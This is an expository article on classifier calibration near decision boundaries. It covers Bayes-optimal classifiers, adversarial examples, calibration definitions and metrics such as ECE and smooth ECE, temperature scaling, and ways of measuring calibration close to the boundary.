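# Calibrated uncertainty near decision boundaries as a target for classifier robustness

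## Classifiers, probabilities and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a blood test, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the function from labelled examples. They also produce a probability for each label, and users often care about this probability as much as about the label itself. A doctor, for example, will treat "malignant, 55%" differently from "malignant, 99%".

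Researchers call a classifier robust if small changes to its inputs don't harm its output, but they disagree about what counts as harm. Some inputs lie between two classes, and a small change to such an input can justify changing its label.

### From scores to labels

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in K raw scores, one per class, which practitioners call logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

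p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, softmax gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the class 1 logit minus the class 0 logit.

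The label is the class with the highest probability. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe a classifier as two functions in sequence, one that produces probabilities and one that picks the largest. The second function discards information, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same label. The probability of the chosen label is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax turns any list of numbers into values that sum to 1, so the formula alone does not make those values meaningful probabilities. The reason to treat them as probabilities comes from training. Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Duarte and colleagues show that the function with the lowest average cross-entropy over the whole data distribution is the true probability of each class given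 the input. A real network only approximates this function, because it learns from a finite sample and cannot represent every function. Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, is one way to judge the approximation.

### The best possible classifier

In a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the true class probability η(x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class 1, given only the information in x. It is a property of the task and does not depend on any model. If x is a blurred photograph, η(x) reflects only what the photograph shows, even if the photographer knows what was in front of the camera.

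If η is known, the best rule is to predict class 1 wherever η(x) is above one half and class 0 elsewhere. This rule is called the Bayes classifier. At a given x, it is wrong with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. The average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier using the same inputs can achieve. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the Bayes error can also be read as the average uncertainty of the labels.

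A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. For the Bayes classifier, it lies where η(x) = 1/2. If η changes gradually, the inputs around this boundary are ambiguous, and no classifier could predict their labels reliably. If a wide gap separates the classes, η can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the boundary runs through a region where hardly any inputs occur.

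### A running example

The simplest useful case has two equally common classes and a single number as input. Inputs from each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1. The input could be a blood measurement that tends to be higher in patients with some disease.

By Bayes' theorem, η(x) is the share of class 1 in the total density at x. The two classes are equally common and have the same variance, so the constants cancel:

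η(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / [exp(−(x − 1)²/2) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2)]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves 1 plus a single exponential, whose exponent is (x − 1)²/2 − (x + 1)²/2 = −2x. Therefore

η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

This is the two-class softmax with a lead of 2x, so a network with logits x and −x would reproduce the true probabilities exactly. The optimal boundary, where η(x) = 1/2, is at 0. The Bayes classifier misclassifies class 1 points below 0, which are more than one standard deviation below their class mean. These make up 15.9% of class 1, and by symmetry the same fraction of class 0 is misclassified, so the Bayes error is 15.9%.

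The true class probability is about 0.55 at x = 0.1 and about 0.98 at x = 2. About 24% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary, but they account for 58% of the Bayes classifier's unavoidable errors.

These numbers depend on how common each class is. If only one person in ten had the disease, η(0) would drop from 0.5 to 0.1 and the optimal boundary would move to about 1.1. Duarte and colleagues warn that developers often train on equal numbers of each class, which makes the resulting probabilities wrong for a population with a different mix.

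### Two reasons for doubt

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with the questions of whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give both questions 50:50 odds, but a dictionary settles the question about the word, and no reference book helps with the coin. Uncertainty like that about the coin is called "aleatoric", and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called "epistemic".

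For a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty means that the input is ambiguous, and epistemic uncertainty means that the model has learned too little. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, explains that more training data of the same kind reduces only epistemic uncertainty. In the running example, a million more observations would locate the boundary precisely but leave η(0.1) at 0.55. A single forecast can also have much of one kind of uncertainty and little of the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite a weather forecaster who is very sure one day that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day estimates 20% from hardly any data.

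The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty counts as aleatoric under one description and epistemic under another. Similarly, two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely once a second feature is measured. Removing information can add uncertainty, and Ushio and colleagues note that people are less certain of an image's label if they see it only after it has been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual two-way split contains contradictions.

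Fixing the input x removes most of the difficulty in separating ambiguity from model error. Any spread of η(x) over the classes is then ambiguity, and any gap between η(x) and the model's probability is the model's error.

### The model's boundary and the optimal one

A trained network's decision boundary may differ from the optimal one for two reasons. The network may be unable to represent the Bayes classifier, or training may fail to find the best function the network can represent, because there is too little data or the optimisation goes wrong.

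Suppose training on a small sample puts the model's boundary at 0.5 in the running example. The error rate rises from 15.9% to 18.8%, because the model now predicts class 0 for inputs between 0 and 0.5, where class 1 is more likely. The model's confidence is also wrong at x = 0.5, where it gives each class a probability of 0.5 but the true probability of class 1 is 0.73. "Near the boundary" can therefore mean near the model's boundary or near the optimal one, where the classes are equally likely, and an input to which the model gives even odds is not necessarily ambiguous.

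### Small changes and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a small change δ added to an input x, giving x + δ. The perturbation radius ε is the largest allowed size of δ, so its meaning depends on how size is measured. The most common measure for images is the max norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. With this norm, researchers usually set ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Another common measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole image.

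Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the results "adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual formal definition, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses, counts a label as wrong if it differs from the correct label of the original x. This causes no problem as long as a change within ε never alters the true class. Szegedy and colleagues assumed this normally holds for images, but it is doubtful at x = 0.1 in the running example, where a shift of 0.2 crosses the optimal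 boundary.

Classifiers often make these errors with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel by ε in whichever direction raised the network's training loss, which takes only one gradient computation. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits.

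Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that small changes to many pixel values add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m, then changing every value by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 can change the score by about 96m. They argue that deep networks, though not plain weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

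### Confident errors far from the optimal boundary

Many adversarial examples are unambiguous inputs that have not crossed the optimal boundary. For example, a model could match η everywhere on the line except in a narrow pocket around x = 2, where it assigns class 0 a probability of 99%. An input at 1.95 might need to move by only a few hundredths to enter the pocket. The true probability of class 1 there is 0.98, so the input's ambiguity would not justify an uncertain prediction, let alone a prediction of class 0.

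Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured how many of a classifier's errors occur near the true boundary. They generated drawings of curves and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Because a program drew the curves, they could compute the true label of any variant and estimate how far each drawing lay from the true boundary. The network reached 98.75% accuracy, and its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases, with 53% in the band closest to the boundary, which held only 6% of all drawings. Small attacks on the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86% and caused errors at almost every distance from the boundary. An attack limited to changing the curve's shape, so that the result was still a proper drawing, lowered accuracy only to 94.8%.

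The drawings are artificial, but ordinary benchmarks give similar results. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images is 0.212 apart in the max norm, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. After the researchers set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest gap in all four datasets was at least three times the usual ε. The images in these datasets are unusually clean, so the measurements are weak evidence about the less clear inputs that a deployed system may receive.

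Nobody knows η for natural photographs, so it is hard to prove that the optimal classifier would have withstood the attack. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) fitted statistical models to faces and digits and sampled new images from them, so that they could compute the optimal classifier. In some of the datasets they built, the optimal boundary itself runs close to nearly every image, so fragility is not always a fault of learning. In 15 others, the optimal classifier was robust but the convolutional network they trained was always fragile. For smiling versus unsmiling faces, fooling the optimal classifier took an average Euclidean change of 3.14, and fooling the network took 0.86. Training the network on up to a million images did not make it significantly more robust. Fooling a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, took 2.23 after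 training on the same data, so the data were sufficient for learning a more robust classifier.

However, most of the successful pixel attacks on the curve drawings produced images that no curve could have generated, and η has no definite value for such inputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that even a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples there, since being optimal on the data does not constrain it anywhere else. High epistemic uncertainty might be justified for an input unlike anything in the training set, but standard networks show little of it. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. They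 propose that adversarial examples are so hard to remove because a region of confident error lies close to almost any image. They judge networks to be still nowhere near as robust as human vision, more than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered.

Calibration near the decision boundary requires a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, especially on the ambiguous inputs close to that boundary. Under label invariance, the predicted label must stay the same when any input, including an ambiguous one, is changed by up to ε.

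## What calibration requires and how it is measured

### Calibration with two classes

A weather forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on many different days is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of those days. The same test applies to a classifier with two classes. If f(x) is the probability it gives to class 1, the classifier is calibrated when, for every value v that f takes,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v,

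where X is a random input and Y is its label. (Learning theorists also speak of a "calibrated surrogate loss", a training loss whose minimisation also minimises the error rate, but this is an unrelated use of the word.)

The definition pools all inputs that receive the same prediction, so a single prediction can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated. A classifier can also meet the definition with much cruder predictions than η. Suppose a classifier in the running example gives class 1 a probability of 0.84 whenever x is above 0 and 0.16 whenever x is below 0. About 84% of the inputs above 0 belong to class 1, so this classifier is calibrated. At x = 0.1, however, it predicts 0.84 when the true probability is 0.55.

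Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove more generally that a classifier is always calibrated if it uses any summary of the input and predicts how common each class is among inputs with the same summary. In the example above, the summary is the sign of x. If the summary keeps all the information in x, the prediction is η itself.

### Calibration with more classes

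With more than two classes, the requirement becomes stricter as it covers more of the K probabilities. The weakest version, confidence calibration, looks only at the probability of the predicted label ŷ:

P(Y = ŷ | confidence = p) = p.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) used this definition, and most later papers on neural networks use "calibration" in the same sense.

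Confidence calibration pools predictions that have the same confidence, whichever label the classifier predicted. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which half of all patients receive diagnosis 1 and half receive diagnosis 2, always with confidence 0.6. Diagnosis 1 is right 20% of the time and diagnosis 2 is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the classifier is confidence calibrated, but its confidence is 0.4 too high for diagnosis 1 and 0.4 too low for diagnosis 2. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted label. Any classifier that meets this requirement is also confidence calibrated, since averaging over the labels preserves the match.

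The difference also appears in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas examined a standard image network's predictions on CIFAR-10 with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. Average confidence and accuracy were almost equal, at about 0.55. But among these predictions, accuracy was only about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

The strongest version of calibration covers the whole probability vector. Among inputs that receive the vector q = (q₁, …, q_K), a fraction q_c must belong to class c, for every class c. Vaicenavicius and colleagues built a three-class example that is top-label calibrated but fails this test. One of its predictions is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), with true frequencies (0.7, 0, 0.3), and another is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with true frequencies (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The true frequencies of class 1 average to the predicted 0.6, although both predicted vectors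 are wrong.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes confidence calibration and whole-vector calibration as equivalent when there are only two classes. This is slightly too strong, because the example of the two diagnoses still shows a difference between them when those are the only classes.

The probabilities of the other classes can matter in practice. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose camera gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 could belong to "person" or to "animal", and the car might need to drive differently in each case. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that, for whole-vector calibration, telling a perfectly calibrated classifier from a badly calibrated one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. This is the main reason researchers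 usually settle for confidence calibration.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A network rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Weather forecasters were already doing this in 1920, when Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts in ten bins. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

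A reliability diagram plots such a table, with each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|.

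Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc_m is the bin's accuracy and conf_m is its average confidence.

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 54 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.60, of which 26 are right. Its accuracy on the first group is 0.90, so it is overconfident there by 0.05. Its accuracy on the second is 0.65, so it is underconfident there by 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, although the two can have very different consequences.

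ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it, so the ECE of an accurate classifier depends mostly on its confident predictions. In Gupta and Ramdas's CIFAR-10 experiment, nearly 92% of the test images had a confidence of at least 0.9. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is calibrated on ambiguous inputs near the boundary, and calibration there needs to be measured separately.

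### Scores that reward true probabilities

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a classifier gives every patient a 10% chance of having it. This classifier is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it is useless for diagnosis because sick and healthy patients get the same score. A good measure must also reward predictions that separate the classes.

Scoring rules compare each prediction with its outcome. For two classes, the Brier score is the average of (f(x) − y)², where y is 1 if the input belongs to class 1 and 0 otherwise. The log score is the cross-entropy that networks minimise in training. Lower scores are better for both.

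To see why these scores reward true probabilities, suppose that class 1 has true probability q and the classifier predicts p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The prediction affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. The expected log score, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if predicting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected result.

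Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference |p − y|, its expected value at q = 0.55 would be 0.55 − 0.10p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the best prediction would be complete certainty about an input whose label is 1 with probability only 0.55.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 0.0001, the Brier penalty is still about 1, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2. The log score has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average log score. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that different scoring rules can also rank the same classifiers differently.

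### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score splits into two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the predictions separate the classes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in a few lines. Group the inputs by prediction, so that a fraction w_k of them receive the prediction p_k, and let q_k be the true frequency of class 1 in that group. Applying the formula for the expected Brier score to each group and averaging gives

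Brier = Σ_k w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ_k w_k q_k(1 − q_k).

The first sum is the calibration loss. The second is the refinement loss, which is zero only if each group contains a single class. Replacing every p_k with q_k would remove the calibration loss and leave the refinement loss unchanged.

The split also applies when the event is "the predicted label is correct". For the 100 predictions above, the calibration loss is 0.0025 and the refinement loss is 0.145. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the Brier score by less than 2%, from 0.1475 to 0.145.

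The running example has three classifiers that are all perfectly calibrated, so they differ only in refinement:

| Prediction for class 1 | Prediction at x = 0.1 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.84 above 0, 0.16 below | 0.84 | 84% | 0 | 0.134 |
| η(x) | 0.55 | 84% | 0 | 0.112 |

The last two classifiers predict the same label for every input and have the same accuracy and ECE. Their Brier scores differ, because the Brier score falls when a classifier gives different probabilities to inputs that differ in ambiguity.

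Even η has a Brier score of 0.112, and no classifier can do better with the same inputs. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with ten examples from three classes, using a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all classes. Their classifier scores 0.71, the sum of a calibration loss of 0.19 and a refinement loss of 0.52. The optimal classifier scores 0.45, so ambiguity accounts for 0.45 of the refinement loss. The other 0.07 arises because their classifier gives the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities.

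*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, for any finite number of classes. But a proper score cannot replace a calibration measure, because a high score might reflect bad calibration or just a hard task. For example, predicting 0.5 for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25.

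### Three problems with ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 predictions in the worked case went into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.81 and the accuracy 0.80. The ECE would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models appeared better calibrated.

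Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but contain fewer predictions, so chance has more influence. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 10 predictions with confidence 0.8, often 7 or 9 of them will be correct instead of 8, and ECE counts the difference as error. The expected gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10 in a bin of 10 such predictions and about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. Small test sets therefore make classifiers look worse calibrated than they are.

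Statisticians can correct for this by subtracting the part of each bin's squared gap that chance alone would produce. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to √B for the corrected estimate and to B for the usual one, where B is the number of bins. The correction applies to the squared calibration error, so the results are not directly comparable with ordinary ECE values.

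The third problem is that an arbitrarily small change in the predictions can change the ECE by almost 1/2, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues consider two equally common inputs, a and b, where a always has label 0 and b always has label 1. Predicting 1/2 for both is calibrated, so the ECE is 0. Suppose the predictions change to 1/2 − δ for a and 1/2 + δ for b, where δ is small and positive. The two inputs no longer share a prediction, so each prediction is compared with the label of one input alone. Both differ from that label by 1/2 − δ, so the ECE is 1/2 − δ.

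The ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. With an odd number of equal bins between 0 and 1, both predictions fall into the middle bin, where the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 1/2 separates the two predictions, and the ECE is almost 1/2.

### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far a classifier's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated one:

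dCE(f) = inf E|f(X) − g(X)|, over all perfectly calibrated g.

In the example with two inputs, the nearest calibrated classifier predicts 1/2 for both, so the distance is δ and shrinks smoothly to zero as δ does.

This distance is hard to compute because it depends on the inputs themselves, while calibration tests normally use only predictions and labels. Błasiok and colleagues prove that two tasks can have identical predictions and labels although the distance is proportional to α in one and to α² in the other, so no measure that uses only predictions and labels can determine the distance exactly. They therefore call a measure consistent if powers of the true distance bound it from above and below, which is not the case for ECE.

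They also suggest fixing binned ECE by adding the bin width to it. The sum is never less than the true distance from calibration. With 15 equal bins, the width is 0.067, which is larger than many ECE values that researchers report, so a small binned ECE does not by itself guarantee good calibration.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average. The residual of a prediction is y − f, the outcome minus the predicted probability. At each point t between 0 and 1, the method averages the residuals of all predictions, using a bell curve K_σ of width σ to give more weight to predictions close to t. It then adds up the absolute values:

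smECE_σ = ∫ |E[K_σ(t, f)(y − f)]| dt.

A wider curve lets more residuals cancel, so smECE_σ falls as σ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width σ at which smECE_σ equals σ, and call this value the smooth ECE. Exactly one such width exists, so users don't have to choose one.

With δ = 0.001 in the two-input example, the smooth ECE is about 0.02 and the ordinary ECE is 0.499. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is always at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance, for a version of the distance that depends only on predictions and labels. These bounds are loose, and a smooth ECE of 0.02 is compatible with any distance from 0.0001 to 0.04.

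Smooth ECE still measures only calibration, so the useless classifier that always predicts the base rate would score perfectly. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that some recalibration methods are hard to compare because the accompanying diagrams don't show how sharply the predictions separate the classes.

The discontinuity may also matter less in practice than in theory. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with a continuous alternative on pre-trained image classifiers and found that the two gave similar values. Their experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that published ECE values for standard image models are not badly misleading. Binned ECE remains the most common measure, and nearly all the results below use it.

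### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made calibration a major topic in deep learning in 2017, when they found that the accurate networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet, a much older and less accurate design.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that large networks overfit the log score. Once a network labels almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of the paper's training runs, the network's probability estimates got worse on test data, as measured by the log score, even though its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

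Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax. Values of T above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them more extreme. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log score on labelled examples that the network did not see in training. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Methods with many parameters often did worse because they overfitted the small set of examples used to tune them.

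Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so temperature scaling leaves every predicted label, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. It also leaves the decision boundary in place, because the two highest logits remain equal at any temperature if they were equal before. In the running example, the model whose boundary lies at 0.5 instead of 0 would therefore still give even odds at 0.5. Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but not a misplaced boundary.

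### How well calibrated current classifiers are

Recent image classifiers are often underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six kinds of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was underconfident, with an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

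Medical classifiers show a similar pattern. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports mild underconfidence in two networks that classify brain scans. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, reduced their ECE from about 0.07 to about 0.02.

These results hold for test data that resemble the data used for tuning. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur and similar effects, accuracy fell faster than confidence. This made the older networks more overconfident, but it improved the ECE of the newer ones because it offset their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling could undo that improvement. On the most severe corruptions, it raised the ECE of one newer network, EVA, by 0.034.

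*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found a related danger in chest X-ray classifiers. The networks were underconfident on the original data, so the best temperatures for that data were below 1. Applying those temperatures to X-rays from a different dataset had mixed effects on ECE but consistently raised the networks' confidence in their wrong predictions. A temperature below 1 makes both correct and incorrect predictions more extreme, and these temperatures suited the balance between the two in the original data.

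Good calibration on clean data is also a poor guide to calibration on changed data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite images. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under heavy simulated cloud, with an ECE of 0.09, but only average under motion blur. Pre-training seems to help. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) finds that classifiers adapted from large pre-trained models stay better calibrated on changed data than classifiers trained from scratch, and attributes this to pre-training rather than model size.

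Language models tend to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research which found that models' next-word probabilities are generally well calibrated after initial training, but that further training on human feedback makes their calibration considerably worse. One cause is that the models that grade answers during this further training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

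*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured calibration in language models that decide whether a text is harmful. ECE ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. Llama flagged far too many harmless texts. Its ECE was 0.730 on harmless texts and 0.030 on harmful ones, a difference that the overall figure does not show.

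## Measuring calibration near the boundary

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be badly overconfident near its decision boundary. Suppose 5% of inputs lie near the boundary, and the classifier gives them a confidence of 0.90 but labels only 55% of them correctly. Suppose the other 95% fall into different bins and are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is then 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.55) = 1.75%, which is about as low as the ECE after temperature scaling of the ImageNet networks that Hekler and colleagues tested.

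The ECE can be even lower if the two groups share a bin. If the other 95% also had a confidence of 0.90 and were right 91.8% of the time, their slight underconfidence would cancel the overconfidence near the boundary, and the ECE would be 0.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a case where low calibration error on pooled data hid poor calibration on individual benchmarks. Jev is a model that detects alignment failures in AI systems. Its ECE was 0.047 across all benchmarks pooled together, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected by chance for a perfectly calibrated detector. Jev still ranked cases well within each benchmark, but its average probability typically differed from the true failure rate by 0.125.

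Measuring calibration separately on inputs near the boundary requires a definition of "near" and a lot of data. Estimating accuracy to within about 0.05 takes roughly 400 inputs, so if only 5% of inputs are near the boundary, the test set needs about 8,000.

### Three meanings of "near"

Defining nearness to the boundary by confidence requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. With two classes, an input is near the boundary if its predicted probability is close to 0.5. With more classes, researchers often use the logit margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. But a search for low-confidence inputs finds only the boundary inputs on which the classifier is already unsure. It would miss all the inputs in the example above, which had a confidence of 0.90.

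Another definition uses distance in input space, meaning the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

d(x) = inf ‖δ‖, over all δ for which x + δ gets a different label from x.

Computing the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary takes too long for large networks, so researchers run an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the distance, since the attack may have missed a smaller one.

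The remaining definition uses stability. An input is near the boundary if mild changes, such as a slight blur or a small rotation, often alter its label. The changes are random or fixed in advance, rather than found by searching for the worst one.

These definitions differ most when a model is confident right up to its boundary. In the running example, the true probabilities correspond to a lead of 2x for the class 1 logit. A model with a lead of 200x has the same boundary, so it predicts the same labels. At x = 0.03, which is 0.03 from the boundary, this model gives class 1 a probability of 0.998, but the true probability is 0.515. The true probability of the likelier class is below 0.9 for about 52% of inputs, but the model's confidence is below 0.9 for only 0.5% of inputs.

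In some networks, confidence agrees well with distance to the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared the logit margin with the estimated distance for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Most of these networks were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on the worst small perturbations of each example. The two quantities ranked the test images similarly, with rank correlations of up to 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two networks had much weaker correlations, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee agreement.

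Ngnawé and colleagues also prove that a cutoff on the logit margin can perfectly separate vulnerable from safe inputs at every ε only if the rankings match exactly. In ordinarily trained networks, distance to the boundary hardly distinguishes ambiguous images from clear ones, because nearly every image is within ε of the boundary.

Inputs at the same distance from the nearest boundary can also differ in stability. If random noise has a standard deviation equal to an input's distance from a flat boundary, it changes the label about 16% of the time. If a second boundary lies equally far away on the opposite side, the chance doubles to about 32%, although the distance to the nearest boundary is the same. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives several examples of this kind. Boundaries can curve around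 an input, and real measurement errors can be larger in some directions than in others.

Scher and Trügler estimated stability on two small datasets, using 10,000 random perturbations of each input. The resulting ranking partly differed from the ranking by distance. Their sampling method works only for inputs with few dimensions, because random samples cover less of the relevant space as dimensions are added.

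All three definitions refer to the model's boundary, which may not be the optimal one.

### Calibration at a decision threshold

The decision boundary may not be at a probability of 0.5. A doctor might order a scan whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 10%, so mistaking a 12% chance for 8% would matter much more than mistaking 52% for 48%. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) proposes measuring the gap between prediction and outcome at a single score, using smoothed densities instead of bins.

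Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, measure calibration over intervals of predictions. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

|E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]|,

where f(X) is the predicted probability, Y is the outcome, and the indicator is 1 if the prediction lies in I and 0 otherwise. An interval can be "everything above 10%", so the measure covers any threshold a user might choose.

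Rossellini and colleagues designed this measure because the alternatives have opposite faults. ECE limits how much a user can lose by trusting the predictions, but it is hard to estimate reliably when predictions vary continuously. The distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed, can be estimated but doesn't limit that loss. Suppose three quarters of inputs have label 1, and a classifier predicts 0.75 − ε for those inputs and 0.75 + ε for the rest, for a tiny ε. Predicting 0.75 for everything would be calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most ε. But a user who acts whenever the prediction is at least 0.75 gets every decision wrong.

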